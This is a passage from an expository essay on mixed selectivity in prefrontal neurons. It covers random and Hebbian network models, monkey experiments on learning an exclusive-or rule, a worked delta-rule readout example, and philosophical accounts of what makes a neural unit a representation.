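The two-object task gave each neuron four chances to pass the test for mixing, because there were four interactions between the first object, the second object and the task. Even allowing for this, mixing was much more common there than in the experiment by Dang and colleagues. The parietal neurons in that experiment passed no more often than neurons without mixing would. The monkeys also had to do different things in the two experiments, so the percentages don't measure a fixed property of the prefrontal cortex.

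*Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* compares the neurons in the last row with a random recurrent network that learned the same task. Two monkeys searched among four targets until one delivered juice, repeated that choice several times, and then began a new search when a signal appeared. In the network, 99.9% of the 1,000 units responded to combinations of the chosen target and the task phase (searching or repeating), but only a third of the monkeys' neurons did.

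Part of this gap comes from the test. With no noise added to the network, even a tiny interaction is detectable, so almost every nonlinear unit will pass. A real neuron passes only if its interaction stands out from its trial-to-trial variability. With moderate noise in the inputs, the share of network units that passed fell to 74%. The share whose mixing also changed over the course of a trial fell from 99% to 15%, close to the 16% among real neurons. But the network performed the task poorly at the noise levels that made its overall pattern of selectivity resemble that of the neurons.

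A random network can also produce neurons that seem to have specialised roles. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (Sederberg and Nemenman, 2020) models the posterior parietal cortex of rodents deciding whether a series of pulses had a high or low average rate. In the recordings the model was meant to explain, some neurons were selective for one of the two choices, and neurons with the same preference tended to fluctuate together. An obvious explanation is that learning or development has wired the neurons into separate pools, one for each choice.

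Sederberg and Nemenman connected excitatory and inhibitory units at random, without any such pools. On average, 36% of the excitatory units were selective, although this ranged from 14% to 82% across 14 networks. Units with the same preference were more strongly correlated, as in the recordings. A linear decoder identified the pulse rate with 69% to 86% accuracy, compared with about 70% to 85% for the real neurons.

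As in Pehlevan and Sompolinsky's simulations, some apparent organisation in the wiring arose by chance. Inhibitory units connected to excitatory units with the opposite preference 24% of the time, even though every pair had the same 20% chance of a connection. The model predicts that a neuron's preference will change if the animal has to distinguish different pulse rates. It does not test nonlinear mixing, because pulse rate is the only variable and "choice" means the correct answer. But it shows that experimenters cannot infer designed pools from selective responses and correlations alone.

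### Adding Hebbian learning

Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties* (2017), tested random wiring more strictly by checking whether one network could match several properties of the data at once. They used the 90 neurons from the two-object task that had enough trials and fired often enough. In their model, groups of input units represented the task and the identity of each object. Each model neuron received input from about a quarter of these units through random positive weights, and passed the sum through an S-shaped function.

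The random network could match the number of neurons with pure selectivity, but then it had too little mixed selectivity. Its neurons also responded too evenly across conditions, and their preferences were not clustered enough. Changing the threshold or the spread of the weights improved the match on some of these measures, but no setting matched all of them.

Just six steps of Hebbian learning brought the model close to the data on all the measures, although only 25% of its neurons had pure selectivity alone, compared with 36% of the real ones. At each step, a model neuron added 20% to the strength of the connections from the three input groups that already drove it most, then scaled its weights to keep their total constant. This rule does not use rewards or correct answers.

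A small example shows how strengthening a few inputs can increase mixing. Suppose a neuron's weights are 2 for stimulus A, 4 for stimulus B, 2 for context 1 and 4 for context 2. Its summed input is 8 for B in context 2, 4 for A in context 1, and 6 in the other two conditions, so it responds only to B in context 2 if its threshold is between 6 and 8. Now suppose the two stronger weights grow by 20% in each of six steps, and all four weights are rescaled after each step to keep their total constant. The weights become about 0.9 and 5.1, and any threshold between 6 and about 10.3 gives the same selectivity. Noise in the inputs acts like a shift in the threshold, so a neuron with a wider range of workable thresholds can tolerate more noise before it loses its selectivity.

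The comparison is evidence against this kind of random network, but not against random wiring in general. The model has no recurrent connections, and its inputs do not mix the task with the objects before they reach the prefrontal layer. Much of the clustering in the data came from preferences for one task or the other. Lindsay and colleagues made such preferences more likely in the model by giving the tasks larger input groups than the objects. The monkeys had finished their training before the recordings began, so the data do not show whether learning changed the mixing.

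The model predicts that during training, mixed selectivity should increase, pure selectivity should decrease slightly, and clusters should emerge. An earlier version, in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014), redirected connections instead of strengthening them. It predicted that the amount of rewiring needed to fit the neurons would rise with an animal's performance.

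Some earlier recordings fit these predictions. Lindsay and colleagues cite an experiment in which training made it much easier to decode whether two stimuli matched, but slightly harder to decode the stimuli themselves. Better match decoding suggests more mixing, but the model predicted that stimulus decoding would also improve.

### Do prefrontal neurons come in types?

Random mixing also suggests that neurons should have a wide range of response patterns instead of falling into a few types. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, arrange the data in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. They call the selectivity categorical if the rows form distinct clusters and category-free otherwise. Each column contains the population's response to one condition, and comparing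 the columns reveals the geometry of the code.

Whether neurons form categories does not determine how many dimensions their activity has. A thousand linear mixed neurons with random weights for a stimulus and a context would be category-free, but their activity would have only two dimensions. Three groups of neurons, identical within each group, would be categorical, yet their activity would have three dimensions if one group were selective for the stimulus, one for the context, and one for stimulus B in context 2. The number of categories does set an upper limit on the number of dimensions, because exact copies of a neuron add none.

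Categories may reveal more about how other areas use the neurons. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that downstream areas can use a population without categories in many ways, while distinct clusters may indicate that neurons have a more fixed function. But a cluster need not correspond to a single task variable. In one study they describe, researchers recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats choosing between rewards that differed in size and probability. The neurons formed clear clusters, but a decoder could extract every task variable from each cluster.

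It is also hard to show that neurons do not fall into categories. A common method describes each neuron by its weights for the task variables and tests whether neurons' weights point in similar directions more often than expected by chance. With many variables there are many possible directions, so a test with a limited number of neurons can easily miss real clusters. Kaufman and colleagues therefore recommend checking how strong the clusters would have to be for the test to detect them.

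They also expect many populations to fall between the two extremes, as the neurons from the two-object task do. Lindsay and colleagues gave these neurons a clustering score of 186, compared with about −23 for shuffled data and 707 for an artificial population with three distinct types. The analysis found mild clustering in the neurons' preferences for individual objects and tasks, but it left out responses to combinations, so it didn't test for clustering in their nonlinear mixing.

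### Learning an exclusive-or rule from scratch

To see how learning changes mixed selectivity, researchers need to record neurons before an animal has mastered a task. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, published in June 2026, reports recordings from two macaques, starting when the animals were first exposed to an exclusive-or rule. In the first experiment, the researchers recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

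The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. On each trial they saw a blue or green circle, followed by a square or diamond. They received a reward when a square followed blue or a diamond followed green, and nothing otherwise. The shapes could also be narrow or broad, but their width never affected the reward.

The monkeys could end a trial early by looking away. As training progressed, they did this more often on unrewarded trials, which suggests they had learned to predict the outcome.

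The researchers described each neuron by three numbers: its selectivity for colour, for shape, and for the exclusive-or of the two. They compared the recorded population with two models:

- In the random model, each of the three numbers comes independently from the same bell curve, so the population is equally selective for all three variables.
- In the minimal model, neurons are selective only for the exclusive-or, the one variable that predicts the reward.

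The participation ratio across the four combinations of colour and shape would be 3 for a large random population and 1 for a minimal one. The researchers showed mathematically that the minimal model makes the exclusive-or easy to decode at low firing rates, because activity related to colour or shape alone does not help. When they trained artificial networks with a strong penalty on activity, the networks also converged on the minimal model, while networks without the penalty kept random mixing. But these networks received the exclusive-or as one of their inputs, so the simulations show which variables a network will keep, not how it could compute the exclusive-or.

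The researchers divided the sessions into four stages. In the first, the selectivity of the monkeys' neurons was statistically indistinguishable from the random model. By the fourth, it had moved significantly away from the random model and towards the minimal one. Decoders became worse at identifying colour, shape and width, but not the exclusive-or. Shattering dimensionality, the average decoding accuracy across all even splits of the conditions, also fell, and the share of variance explained by the largest component of the activity rose from 47% to 58%.

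Nonlinear mixing remained after the change towards minimal selectivity. A neuron that responds only to the exclusive-or of colour and shape has nonlinear mixed selectivity for those two variables, even if it would count as pure for the variable "a reward is coming". Learning reduced the variety of responses and left more of the population selective for the combination that mattered. This partly fits Lindsay and colleagues' prediction that learning would favour mixed over pure selectivity, but it does not fit their model's improvement in decoding the individual variables.

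The match with the random model is limited evidence for random mixing, because the comparison uses only the variances of the three selectivity numbers and the covariances between them. These would be identical if the population consisted of three distinct types of neuron, with a third responding only to colour, a third only to shape and a third only to the exclusive-or, provided that the types had equal response strengths and balanced preferences. Distinguishing this population from a randomly mixed one would require a test for clusters like the one Kaufman and colleagues describe.

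The first stage also covers five sessions for one monkey and three for the other, each with at least 801 trials, so the monkeys had probably learned something about the task during it. Signals related to the exclusive-or could therefore reflect an early expectation of reward as well as mixing that existed before training. Even if the mixing was already there, the recordings do not show whether random connections produced it.

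### Extending the rule to new colours

In the first experiment, the exclusive-or also perfectly predicted reward, so neurons that appeared to represent the rule might instead have represented the expectation of juice or preparation for a movement. The researchers addressed this in two ways.

They first reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched. Correct answers earned a reward whether the shapes matched or not, so a signal for "match" could not simply be a prediction of reward. Learning again moved the neurons towards minimal selectivity.

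They also ran a second experiment with the original two monkeys, recording 356 neurons. They added two colours, pink and khaki, which had the same relationship to the shapes as blue and green. When one of these four colours appeared, the monkey could know which shape would bring a reward, but not which shape would follow. Neural activity then could therefore reflect the context, meaning the rule in force, without predicting the reward.

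At first, the neurons mainly distinguished the new colours from the familiar ones, which the researchers interpret as a response to novelty. In the second stage, their selectivity resembled the random model, and in the last two it moved towards selectivity for context alone. Random-looking mixing therefore appeared again even though the monkeys already knew the rule, but this time it was not the starting point.

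The neurons also came to respond similarly to corresponding colours. In the first stage, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not predict its preference between the new colours that played the same roles (correlation −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the fourth stage, the correlation was 0.37. A decoder trained to identify the context from one pair of colours also became better at identifying it from the other pair, and by the end it did almost as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same pair. Ordinary decoding of context did not change significantly, so learning had changed the format of the information instead of adding to it.

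The signal for the exclusive-or itself generalised to the new colours from the first stage. The researchers suggest this was easier because both sets of colours used the same shapes. The monkeys also seem to have benefited from prior learning, since they looked away from unrewarded trials more selectively in the first sessions with the new colours than at the start of the original task.

These experiments tracked populations rather than individual neurons, because the researchers moved the electrodes before every session to sample new cells, then pooled neurons across sessions and both monkeys. They therefore could not tell whether neurons with random-looking selectivity later became selective for the rule, or whether some neurons became less active while others took over. Recording the same neurons throughout training could distinguish these possibilities.

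The fall in dimensionality may also depend on the task. These monkeys worked with a single rule from the first day, and the width of the shapes was never relevant. The monkeys in the two-object task had to remember two objects and their order, then use that information in two kinds of test. The paper on the exclusive-or experiments suggests that high-dimensional activity may persist when animals must switch between conflicting tasks, because it would preserve flexibility and reduce interference. It also points out that many other experiments teach a task in parts or in separate blocks, which could lead neurons to keep information that is irrelevant at a given moment.

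Learning can also increase nonlinear mixing over a much shorter time. Dang and colleagues kept one reference location the same throughout each day's session, and their monkeys' overall performance improved as that location became familiar. Over the same period, the average F-ratio for nonlinear mixing in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex rose from 0.99 to 1.15. The monkeys already knew the rule and were learning where the second square was likely to appear, which made its location more informative. Most of the increase came from neurons becoming more selective for that location.

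## What a readout neuron uses from its inputs

When learning changes only a readout's weights, a common rule is the delta rule, which adjusts each weight based on how active the input was and how far the output was from its target. The rule does not use a description of what the input responds to.

### A readout learns exclusive-or

If unit *i* has activity *h*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, the readout's output *y* is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. When the target is *t*, each weight changes by

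Δ*w*ᵢ = η × (*t* − *y*) × *h*ᵢ

where η is the learning rate and *t* − *y* is the error. The rule works by reducing the squared error. Half the squared error has a slope of −(*t* − *y*)*h*ᵢ with respect to *w*ᵢ, so each step moves every weight downhill.

Take two on-off inputs, *a* and *b*, and four threshold units with invented random weights.

| Unit | Weight from *a* | Weight from *b* | Threshold | Fires for |
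|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | *a* only, both |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | both |
| 3 | −0.7 | 1.2 | −0.3 | neither, *b* only, both |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | *b* only |

The readout has to learn exclusive-or, so its target is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Its weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5. The next table shows two passes through the four conditions.

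| Condition | Active units | Output | Target | Error | New weights, units 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| *a* only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| *b* only | 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| *a* only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| *b* only | 3, 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.25, 0.75 |
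| Both | 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.375, −0.625, 0.125, 0.75 |

After a third round, the outputs for the four conditions are 0.05, 0.58, 0.89 and −0.11, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all of them correctly. With more rounds the weights approach 1, −1, 0 and 1, which give the targets exactly.

The learning rate has to be small enough for the number of active units. When the "both" condition is first presented, three weights fall by 0.5 each, so the readout's output drops from 1 to −0.5 and overshoots the target. With three active units, any rate above two thirds would increase the error.

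The calculation doesn't use the last column of the first table. Unit 4 gained weight because it was active when the output was too low. Its tuning affected the result only by making it active then.

### The case for an unlabeled basis

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) write in *Why neurons mix* that the activity of a single mixed-selective neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself", because its response to one variable depends on other variables. Its activity can therefore be interpreted only together with that of other neurons. They add that a population with sufficiently diverse responses forms a basis for a linear readout.

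Their reason shows that a single neuron's activity is often ambiguous, but not that it is meaningless. Units 3 and 4 both have nonlinear mixed selectivity, yet when unit 3 fires, it rules out one of the four conditions, and when unit 4 fires, it identifies the condition.

The units are replaceable, which gives a stronger argument. Fusi and colleagues do not make it, but it follows from how readouts learn. Suppose we discard the four units and draw four new ones. One happens to fire when *a* is off, one when only *a* is on, one when at least one input is on, and one when both are on. Only the last response occurred in the old layer. With the same learning rule, learning rate and order of conditions, the readout now classifies every condition correctly after one round, and its weights approach 0, 0, 1 and −1.

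The new layer learned faster by luck, and another draw of four units might have made the task impossible. These differences mostly average out in a large layer, where the statistics of the weights matter more than their individual values. The argument is that if no particular response is necessary, only the range of functions that the units can build together helps explain how the readout succeeds, not what each unit responds to.

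Algebra supports the same conclusion. Let *A* be any invertible matrix, and replace the activity pattern *h* with *Ah*, so that each new cell carries a weighted sum of the old units' activity. Changing the readout's weights to match leaves its output exactly the same:

*w*·*h* = (*A*⁻ᵀ*w*)·(*Ah*)

where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of *A*, transposed. The right-hand side is *w*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*Ah*, in which *A*⁻¹ and *A* cancel.

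For example, suppose two cells replace units 1 and 2, one carrying the sum of their activities and the other the difference, *h*₁ − *h*₂. The old weights were 1 and −1. The new weights are 0 for the sum cell and 1 for the difference cell, so the readout ignores the sum cell. The difference cell is active only when *a* is on and *b* is off. The output is the same in both cases, but an experimenter would find different cells contributing to it. The readout's function therefore fixes a space of activity patterns, but not the axes that the individual cells provide.

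An invertible linear transformation of the inputs doesn't change which functions a linear readout can compute, but it can change how quickly the readout learns them. Under the delta rule, if one unit's activity is ten times larger, its weight changes ten times as much at each step for the same error. That change is then multiplied by the larger activity, so the unit's contribution to the output changes a hundred times as much. Only rotations and reflections of the axes preserve both the available functions and the course of learning. The same restriction applies when each cell has independent noise of equal size.

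### What each unit does after training

The first reply to the replaceability argument is that it always allows the readout to relearn. The original layer has final weights of 1, −1, 0 and 1. Swapping the outgoing connections of units 2 and 4 without retraining the readout changes the outputs for the four conditions to 0, 1, −1 and 2, which is wrong whenever *b* is on. In the trained circuit, unit 2 lowers the output when both inputs are on, and unit 4 cannot do this through unit 2's connection.

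The general result of swapping units *i* and *j* is to change the output by

(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)(*h*ⱼ − *h*ᵢ)

Swapping units 1 and 4 doesn't change the output, because their weights are equal. In a layer of thousands, one swap will usually change the output very little, since each unit contributes only a small part of it. Shuffling all the connections would destroy what the readout had learned. Each unit therefore has a definite role after training, though it may be tiny in a large layer.

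An experimenter who records only activity could miss such roles. Ostojic and Fusi review simulations of a network that receives two stimuli and a context cue, and must report the value of the first stimulus in the first context and of the second stimulus in the second. If the output weights are initially large, training changes almost only those weights, and the hidden units keep their random mixed selectivity. Yet for units active in the first context, the input weights from the first stimulus become correlated with the output weights, and the same happens with the second stimulus for units active in the second context. The units form two groups with different roles, which are visible in their connections but not in their tuning.

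A unit can also have several roles at once. In the original layer, unit 2 has a weight of 1 in a readout that learns to detect "both" and a weight of −1 in the exclusive-or readout. Fusi and colleagues report that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. They point out that if each cell could serve only one task, a monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks.

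Another reply is that random units, like words, can be replaceable and still have meanings. English speakers could have used a different sound for "dog", as French speakers do, and the word would still mean something. This example shows that replaceable things can have meanings, but it does not show that the meanings of random units contribute to the layer's success. "Chien" keeps the meaning of "dog" and changes only the sound, whereas redrawing a random unit changes what it responds to. If a unit's tuning were its meaning, the redrawn layer would have different meanings throughout, and the readout would perform just as well.

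A third reply is that brains cannot use every set of axes the algebra allows, because neurons cannot fire at negative rates and every spike uses energy. Suppose two independent variables each vary evenly between 0 and 1, and two pure neurons fire at rates equal to them. Their average energy use, measured as the sum of squared rates, is 0.67. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one neuron carry the scaled sum and the other the scaled difference. The difference runs from −0.71 to 0.71, so the second neuron needs a constant extra rate of 0.71 to keep its rate from going negative. Average energy use rises to 1.17, or 75% more, for the same information. Ostojic and Fusi cite related arguments that whether variables line up with single neurons can matter for computation.

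Limits on wiring and activity also make some axes more useful than others. The trained exclusive-or readout uses three of the original units, but would need only two connections if the circuit contained the difference cell. If a brain benefits from sparse activity, a sparse code and a dense, rotated version of it are not equivalent for that brain. These constraints help explain why single neurons sometimes line up with meaningful variables. They explain less about a randomly wired unit, whose axis is special only because a cell happens to encode it.

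Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the design from a particular trained circuit. No individual unit is necessary to the design, and other random units would do about as well, which explains why flies with different Kenyon cell wiring can all learn about odours. In a trained circuit, however, each unit has a particular response and weight, and an explanation of why one fly avoided an odour on one occasion would have to mention them. The replaceability argument therefore supports an unlabeled basis in the design, but does not show that a unit in the trained circuit lacks a role. Whether such a role amounts to content is a separate question.

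### How decoding helps to fix what a population represents

In *Neural Engineering*, Eliasmith and Anderson (2003) include the use of neural activity in their definition of representation. They compare neural representation to Morse code, which requires a way to turn letters into dots and dashes and a way to turn those back into letters. For neurons, encoding is how activity depends on a stimulus, and decoding is how later processes extract information from that activity.

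A hypothetical neuron fires most strongly when an animal sees a face at a certain angle. In an experiment where the eyes always point the same way as the face, face direction and eye direction predict the neuron's firing equally well. But if later stages use that firing to determine where the eyes are pointing, the best interpretation is that the neuron represents eye direction. An experimenter who measures only the neuron's tuning will miss how later stages use its firing.

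A population may have many readouts, each computing a different quantity. Eliasmith and Anderson propose that the population represents the variable that all these quantities are functions of. In one of their examples, a population responds to horizontal and vertical velocity, and its readouts compute the squared speed, the vertical velocity, and the cube of the sum of the two velocities. All three are functions of the velocity vector, so the population represents that vector, although no readout extracts it. The neurons also respond to another variable, perhaps light intensity, but no readout uses it, so on this account the neurons do not represent it. The same is true of blows to the head, which also change their firing.

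This rule can leave more than one candidate, because two quantities may each be a function of the other. Eliasmith and Anderson break ties by choosing the quantity that belongs to a useful scientific theory, which is why they prefer velocity to its square. Velocity and its cube would be a better example of a tie, since squaring a velocity loses its direction.

Oddly, the criterion implies that adding readouts to a random layer can change what the layer represents, even though its units' firing stays the same. Eliasmith and Anderson do not discuss this case. If the four-unit layer has only the exclusive-or readout, it represents exclusive-or, because everything decoded from it is a function of exclusive-or. Adding a readout for "both" makes the layer represent the number of inputs that are on, and adding a third for *a* alone makes it represent *a* and *b* separately.

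Eliasmith and Anderson have a partial answer, because they also require a plausible account of the encoding. In their model of the vestibular system, which senses head movement, one population receives signals about rotation and acceleration, and its only readout extracts a particular product of the two. They argue that the population still represents the incoming signals rather than the product, because a real population would probably have other readouts, and neurons that encoded the product directly would need implausible tuning. By the same reasoning, the random layer could represent *a* and *b* from the start. But this argument relies on readouts that nobody has observed and on judgements about which tuning is plausible, so the decoding weights alone do not settle what a population represents.

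In *Neurosemantics and categories*, Eliasmith (2005) states that decoders determine content, meaning the properties that the activity ascribes to something. One finds the decoders by minimising the difference between the signal and its decoded version over all inputs. The delta rule does something similar gradually, but its target is whatever output a task requires rather than the represented signal. Eliasmith counts single neurons as basic vehicles only because they are functional units, not because each carries content. He allows that a set containing one neuron, such as an edge detector, could carry content.

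On this view, the elements of a basis can have labels. Eliasmith and Anderson describe a point on a plane using three directions 120 degrees apart, one more than necessary. If the directions point south and 60 degrees to either side of north, a point 3 kilometres north has activities of −3, 1.5 and 1.5. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activity, adds the results and takes two thirds of the total. Each activity has an obvious label, the point's distance along that direction. But adding the same amount to all three activities doesn't change the decoded point, because the three directions sum to zero. For example, adding 3 gives 0, 4.5 and 4.5, which also decodes to 3 kilometres north. The extra direction is still useful because independent noise of a given size adds a third less variance to the decoded position than it would with two directions at right angles.

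Random expansion units are harder to label because their responses are nonlinear and irregular. But Eliasmith and Anderson find that varied neurons make a better representation than identical ones, so they advise experimenters to report how response properties are distributed across a population instead of describing a few typical cells in detail.

### Do low-dimensional descriptions serve the brain or the analyst?

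If a readout uses a space of activity and not its axes, perhaps researchers should describe the space and ignore the individual neurons. Dimension reduction does something like this by replacing the activity of many neurons with a few shared patterns. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) asks whether such patterns are how the brain works or only a convenient way to understand the data.

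"Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction" distinguishes two views of the activity patterns that neurons in a population share. The weak principle treats these patterns as a convenient way to describe the data, while the strong principle holds that they are the signal the circuit computes with and that each neuron is a noisy component of it. Under the strong principle, a neuron that fires before a mouse turns left would do so because it contributes heavily to the population's "left" pattern, and its apparent tuning would be a by-product.

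A neuron can have mixed responses because it contributes to a few shared patterns of activity, but mixed responses can also fill many dimensions, as they do in a random expansion. Mixed selectivity is therefore not enough to tell whether a population's activity is low- or high-dimensional. The invariance of the readout is not enough either, because it holds for spaces of any size.

The number of dimensions in neural activity is hard to interpret. Humphries discusses a recording of about 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, in which 128 shared components accounted for about 86% of the variance. The researchers called this high-dimensional, but 128 is only about 1% of the maximum possible. It may be an overestimate if the activity lies on a curved surface, because the method finds flat spaces. The recording also captured only two frames per second, and averaging over long periods makes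 neurons look more alike, which may have lowered the count.

Experiments that test whether the brain depends on the shared patterns are more useful. In one that Humphries describes, monkeys controlled a cursor with the activity of about 90 recorded units in the motor cortex. This activity occupied about ten dimensions. The experimenters then changed the mapping from activity to cursor movement. The monkeys learned the new mapping faster and more accurately when it used the existing dimensions than when it required activity outside them. Later work found that they had kept the same set of activity patterns and changed which pattern they produced for each intended movement. Models of random expansion learn by changing the readout weights, but the monkeys could not do this because the readout was a computer program whose weights the experimenters set.

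There is also evidence against treating single neurons as mere components. Humphries notes that a survey of gene activity found 117 classes of neuron in the mouse cortex, yet models can reproduce the cortex's low-dimensional activity with very few cell types. This variety would be hard to explain if only the shared patterns of activity mattered. He concludes that the brain follows both principles. The best evidence for low-dimensional activity comes from systems that control simple movements or track simple quantities such as head direction, while vision probably needs many more dimensions.

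An experiment on the leech shows how population analysis can identify a single neuron that influences behaviour. Some neurons fired very differently depending on whether the nervous system was producing the pattern for swimming or for crawling, but changing their activity did not affect which pattern occurred. The experimenters then found another neuron that contributed most to separating the two patterns in the low-dimensional space of population activity. Suppressing it favoured swimming, and exciting it favoured crawling. The population analysis identified the important direction better than single-cell tuning had, but the experimenters could still act on that direction through one cell.

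## Whether a single randomly wired unit is a representation

In the layer that learned exclusive-or, unit 2 has random input weights of 0.6 and 0.9 and a threshold of 1.1, so it fires only when *a* and *b* are both on. Training changes the weight of its connection to the readout from zero to −1, but leaves its input connections and responses unchanged. If the unit becomes a representation during training, the reason must lie at least partly outside it.

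### Receptors, relays and hidden units

The untrained unit qualifies as a receptor because it responds reliably to one state of the inputs. In *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey argues that being a receptor is not enough to make something a representation. Even a purely mechanical explanation of a mental capacity, one that involves no representations, would need internal states that change in response to particular inputs. If every such state represented its input, a non-representational explanation of the mind would be almost inconceivable, which Ramsey takes as a sign that this criterion for representation is wrong.

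A random layer illustrates his point, because nearly every unit in it would respond reliably to some set of conditions even though its weights were drawn by chance.

After training, unit 2 also affects the readout. It fires when 0.6*a* + 0.9*b* exceeds 1.1, which lowers the readout's output by 1. On Ramsey's view, it is still only a relay, like hidden units in artificial networks generally. Saying that unit 2 represents both inputs being on doesn't help us predict any output that we couldn't already predict from the weights.

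Ramsey also considers the idea that a network's knowledge belongs to its whole architecture, which he calls the tacit notion of representation. On that view, the four readout weights in this circuit would together encode the exclusive-or rule. He replies that the weights give the circuit a disposition to respond in certain ways, and that a disposition need not stand in for anything.

He does accept an internal model as a representation. He compares two imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. One has a rod that turns the steering away from the wall whenever the wall pushes the rod in. The other has a rudder that runs along a groove inside the car, and the front wheels follow the rudder's orientation. The groove works as a map of the track. Unit 2 resembles the rod, which only reacts to the wall.

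Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that receptors and internal models turn out to be the same kind of thing once we spell out what each involves. The rod, for instance, could count as a very small map, with two positions for two states of the wall. If Morgan is right, Ramsey cannot accept models as representations and reject receptors. But that would not show that unit 2 is a representation, since a sceptic could reject both.

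Artiga argues that many states of animals, plants and bacteria, such as detectors, are genuine representations. His examples include the Venus flytrap's trigger hairs and the mechanisms some mosquitoes use to find human hosts by detecting lactic acid, ammonia and carbon dioxide. These are all useful to the organism. An untrained unit has no such use, so calling it a representation would need a further argument even if Artiga is right about these cases.

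### What learning recruits

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) offers a way to distinguish the trained unit from the untrained one. A state indicates a condition if it reliably occurs only when the condition holds. It represents the condition if it also has the function of indicating it, and it can acquire this function by being used because of what it indicates. Dretske's example is the metal strip in a thermostat, which an engineer makes part of the furnace's switch because it bends as the temperature changes. In an animal, learning can give an internal state this kind of function by making it a cause of some movement because of what it indicates.

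On this account, the untrained unit indicates that both inputs are on but does not represent it. The account also explains how training makes error possible. Suppose noise makes unit 2 fire when only *a* is on. Before training, this is just a stray response, but after training it lowers the output from 1 to 0, which is wrong, so we can say the unit failed to do its job.

However, the delta rule sets each weight according to what the rest of the layer is doing. If unit 2 were alone in the layer, its weight would never change, because it fires only when the target is 0, and the output would already be 0 at those times. In the original layer, its weight first changed because units 1 and 3 had pushed the output up to 1 when both inputs were on, and learning used unit 2 to cancel that error.

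The next table shows how much the other units matter. In every row, unit 2 responds to the same condition, and the readout learns from the same exclusive-or targets.

| Other units in the layer | Final weight of unit 2 |
|---|---|
| None (the readout fails) | 0 |
| One that fires for *a*, one that fires for *b* | −2 |
| Units 1, 3 and 4 | −1 |
| One that fires for *a* alone, one that fires for *b* alone | 0 |
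| One silent only for both, one silent only for *a* alone, one silent only for *b* alone | +2 |

What the unit indicates therefore cannot explain its weight without help from the rest of the layer. The exact rule is simple. Take the weighted sum of the other units that best matches unit 2's response, and let *e* be the part of the response left over in each condition. The final weight is then

*w* = (sum of *t* × *e*) / (sum of *e*²)

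where *t* is the target and both sums run over the four conditions. With the pure *a* and *b* units in the second row, *e* is 0 for neither input, −1/3 for either input alone and 1/3 for both. The formula gives (−2/3)/(1/3), or −2. The readout uses only what unit 2 adds to its companions.

Dretske can reasonably answer that an engineer could wire the same metal strip to turn a furnace on or to turn an air conditioner off, and would choose it in both cases because it indicates temperature. What a state does always depends on the rest of the system. His account requires only that a state have its job partly because of what it indicates, and unit 2 would usually have received a different weight if it had fired in different conditions.

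The answer is more convincing for a large layer. When the readout's weights start at zero, the delta rule gives each threshold unit a weight equal to

*w*ᵢ = the sum of *c*ₖ over the conditions *k* in which the unit fires

where *c*ₖ is the learning rate times all the errors that occurred in condition *k*. In a small layer, these *c* values depend on which other units chance has supplied. In a large one, they depend almost entirely on the statistics of the wiring. Take the layer in which each unit draws two weights and a threshold from the same bell curve, with inputs of −1 or +1. If it has *m* units and learns exclusive-or, a unit that fires only when both inputs are on will end up with a weight close to −5.3/*m*, whichever other units the layer contains. A unit that fires only for *a* alone will end up near +6.1/*m*.

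In such a layer, the unit's own response explains its weight, and the other units act as a stable background. But each unit has little effect on the output. With 1,000 units, silencing the one that fires for both inputs changes the output by only about 0.005.

Ramsey objects to Dretske on different grounds. Even if learning selects a state because it indicates something, the state may still work only as a relay. His counterexample, which Akagi discusses, is the firing pin of a gun. A gunsmith installs the pin because it moves when someone pulls the trigger, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger being pulled.

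The firing pin is uncomfortably similar to unit 2. A dropped gun can fire without anyone touching the trigger, much as noise can make unit 2 fire when only *a* is on, so the possibility of error does not distinguish them. Akagi's restriction to organisms would exclude the firing pin and could admit a fly's Kenyon cell. But it would also exclude the same circuit running on a computer, which is odd if what matters is how the circuit works.

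*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* distinguishes more helpfully between information that helps explain a behavior and information that is merely present. We can explain why the output fell by mentioning only that unit 2 fired. To explain why the fall was usually correct, we have to mention that the unit fires only when both inputs are on. Nothing depends on that correlation before training, but it has a real explanatory role afterward. A firing pin's usefulness also depends on a correlation, however. Dretske and Ramsey disagree about whether such a role is enough for representation, and no further fact about the circuit would settle their disagreement.

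### Consumers and exploited relations

Ruth Millikan argues that the content of a representation depends on whatever uses it, which she calls its consumer. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past successes. When a honeybee dances, for example, the other bees are the consumers. They find nectar because the angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the flowers, so the dance represents that direction.

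Before training, the unit has no consumer, meaning no downstream system that uses its firing. After training, the readout is the obvious candidate. When the unit's firing helps the readout give a correct answer, both inputs are on, so the unit seems to represent that both are on.

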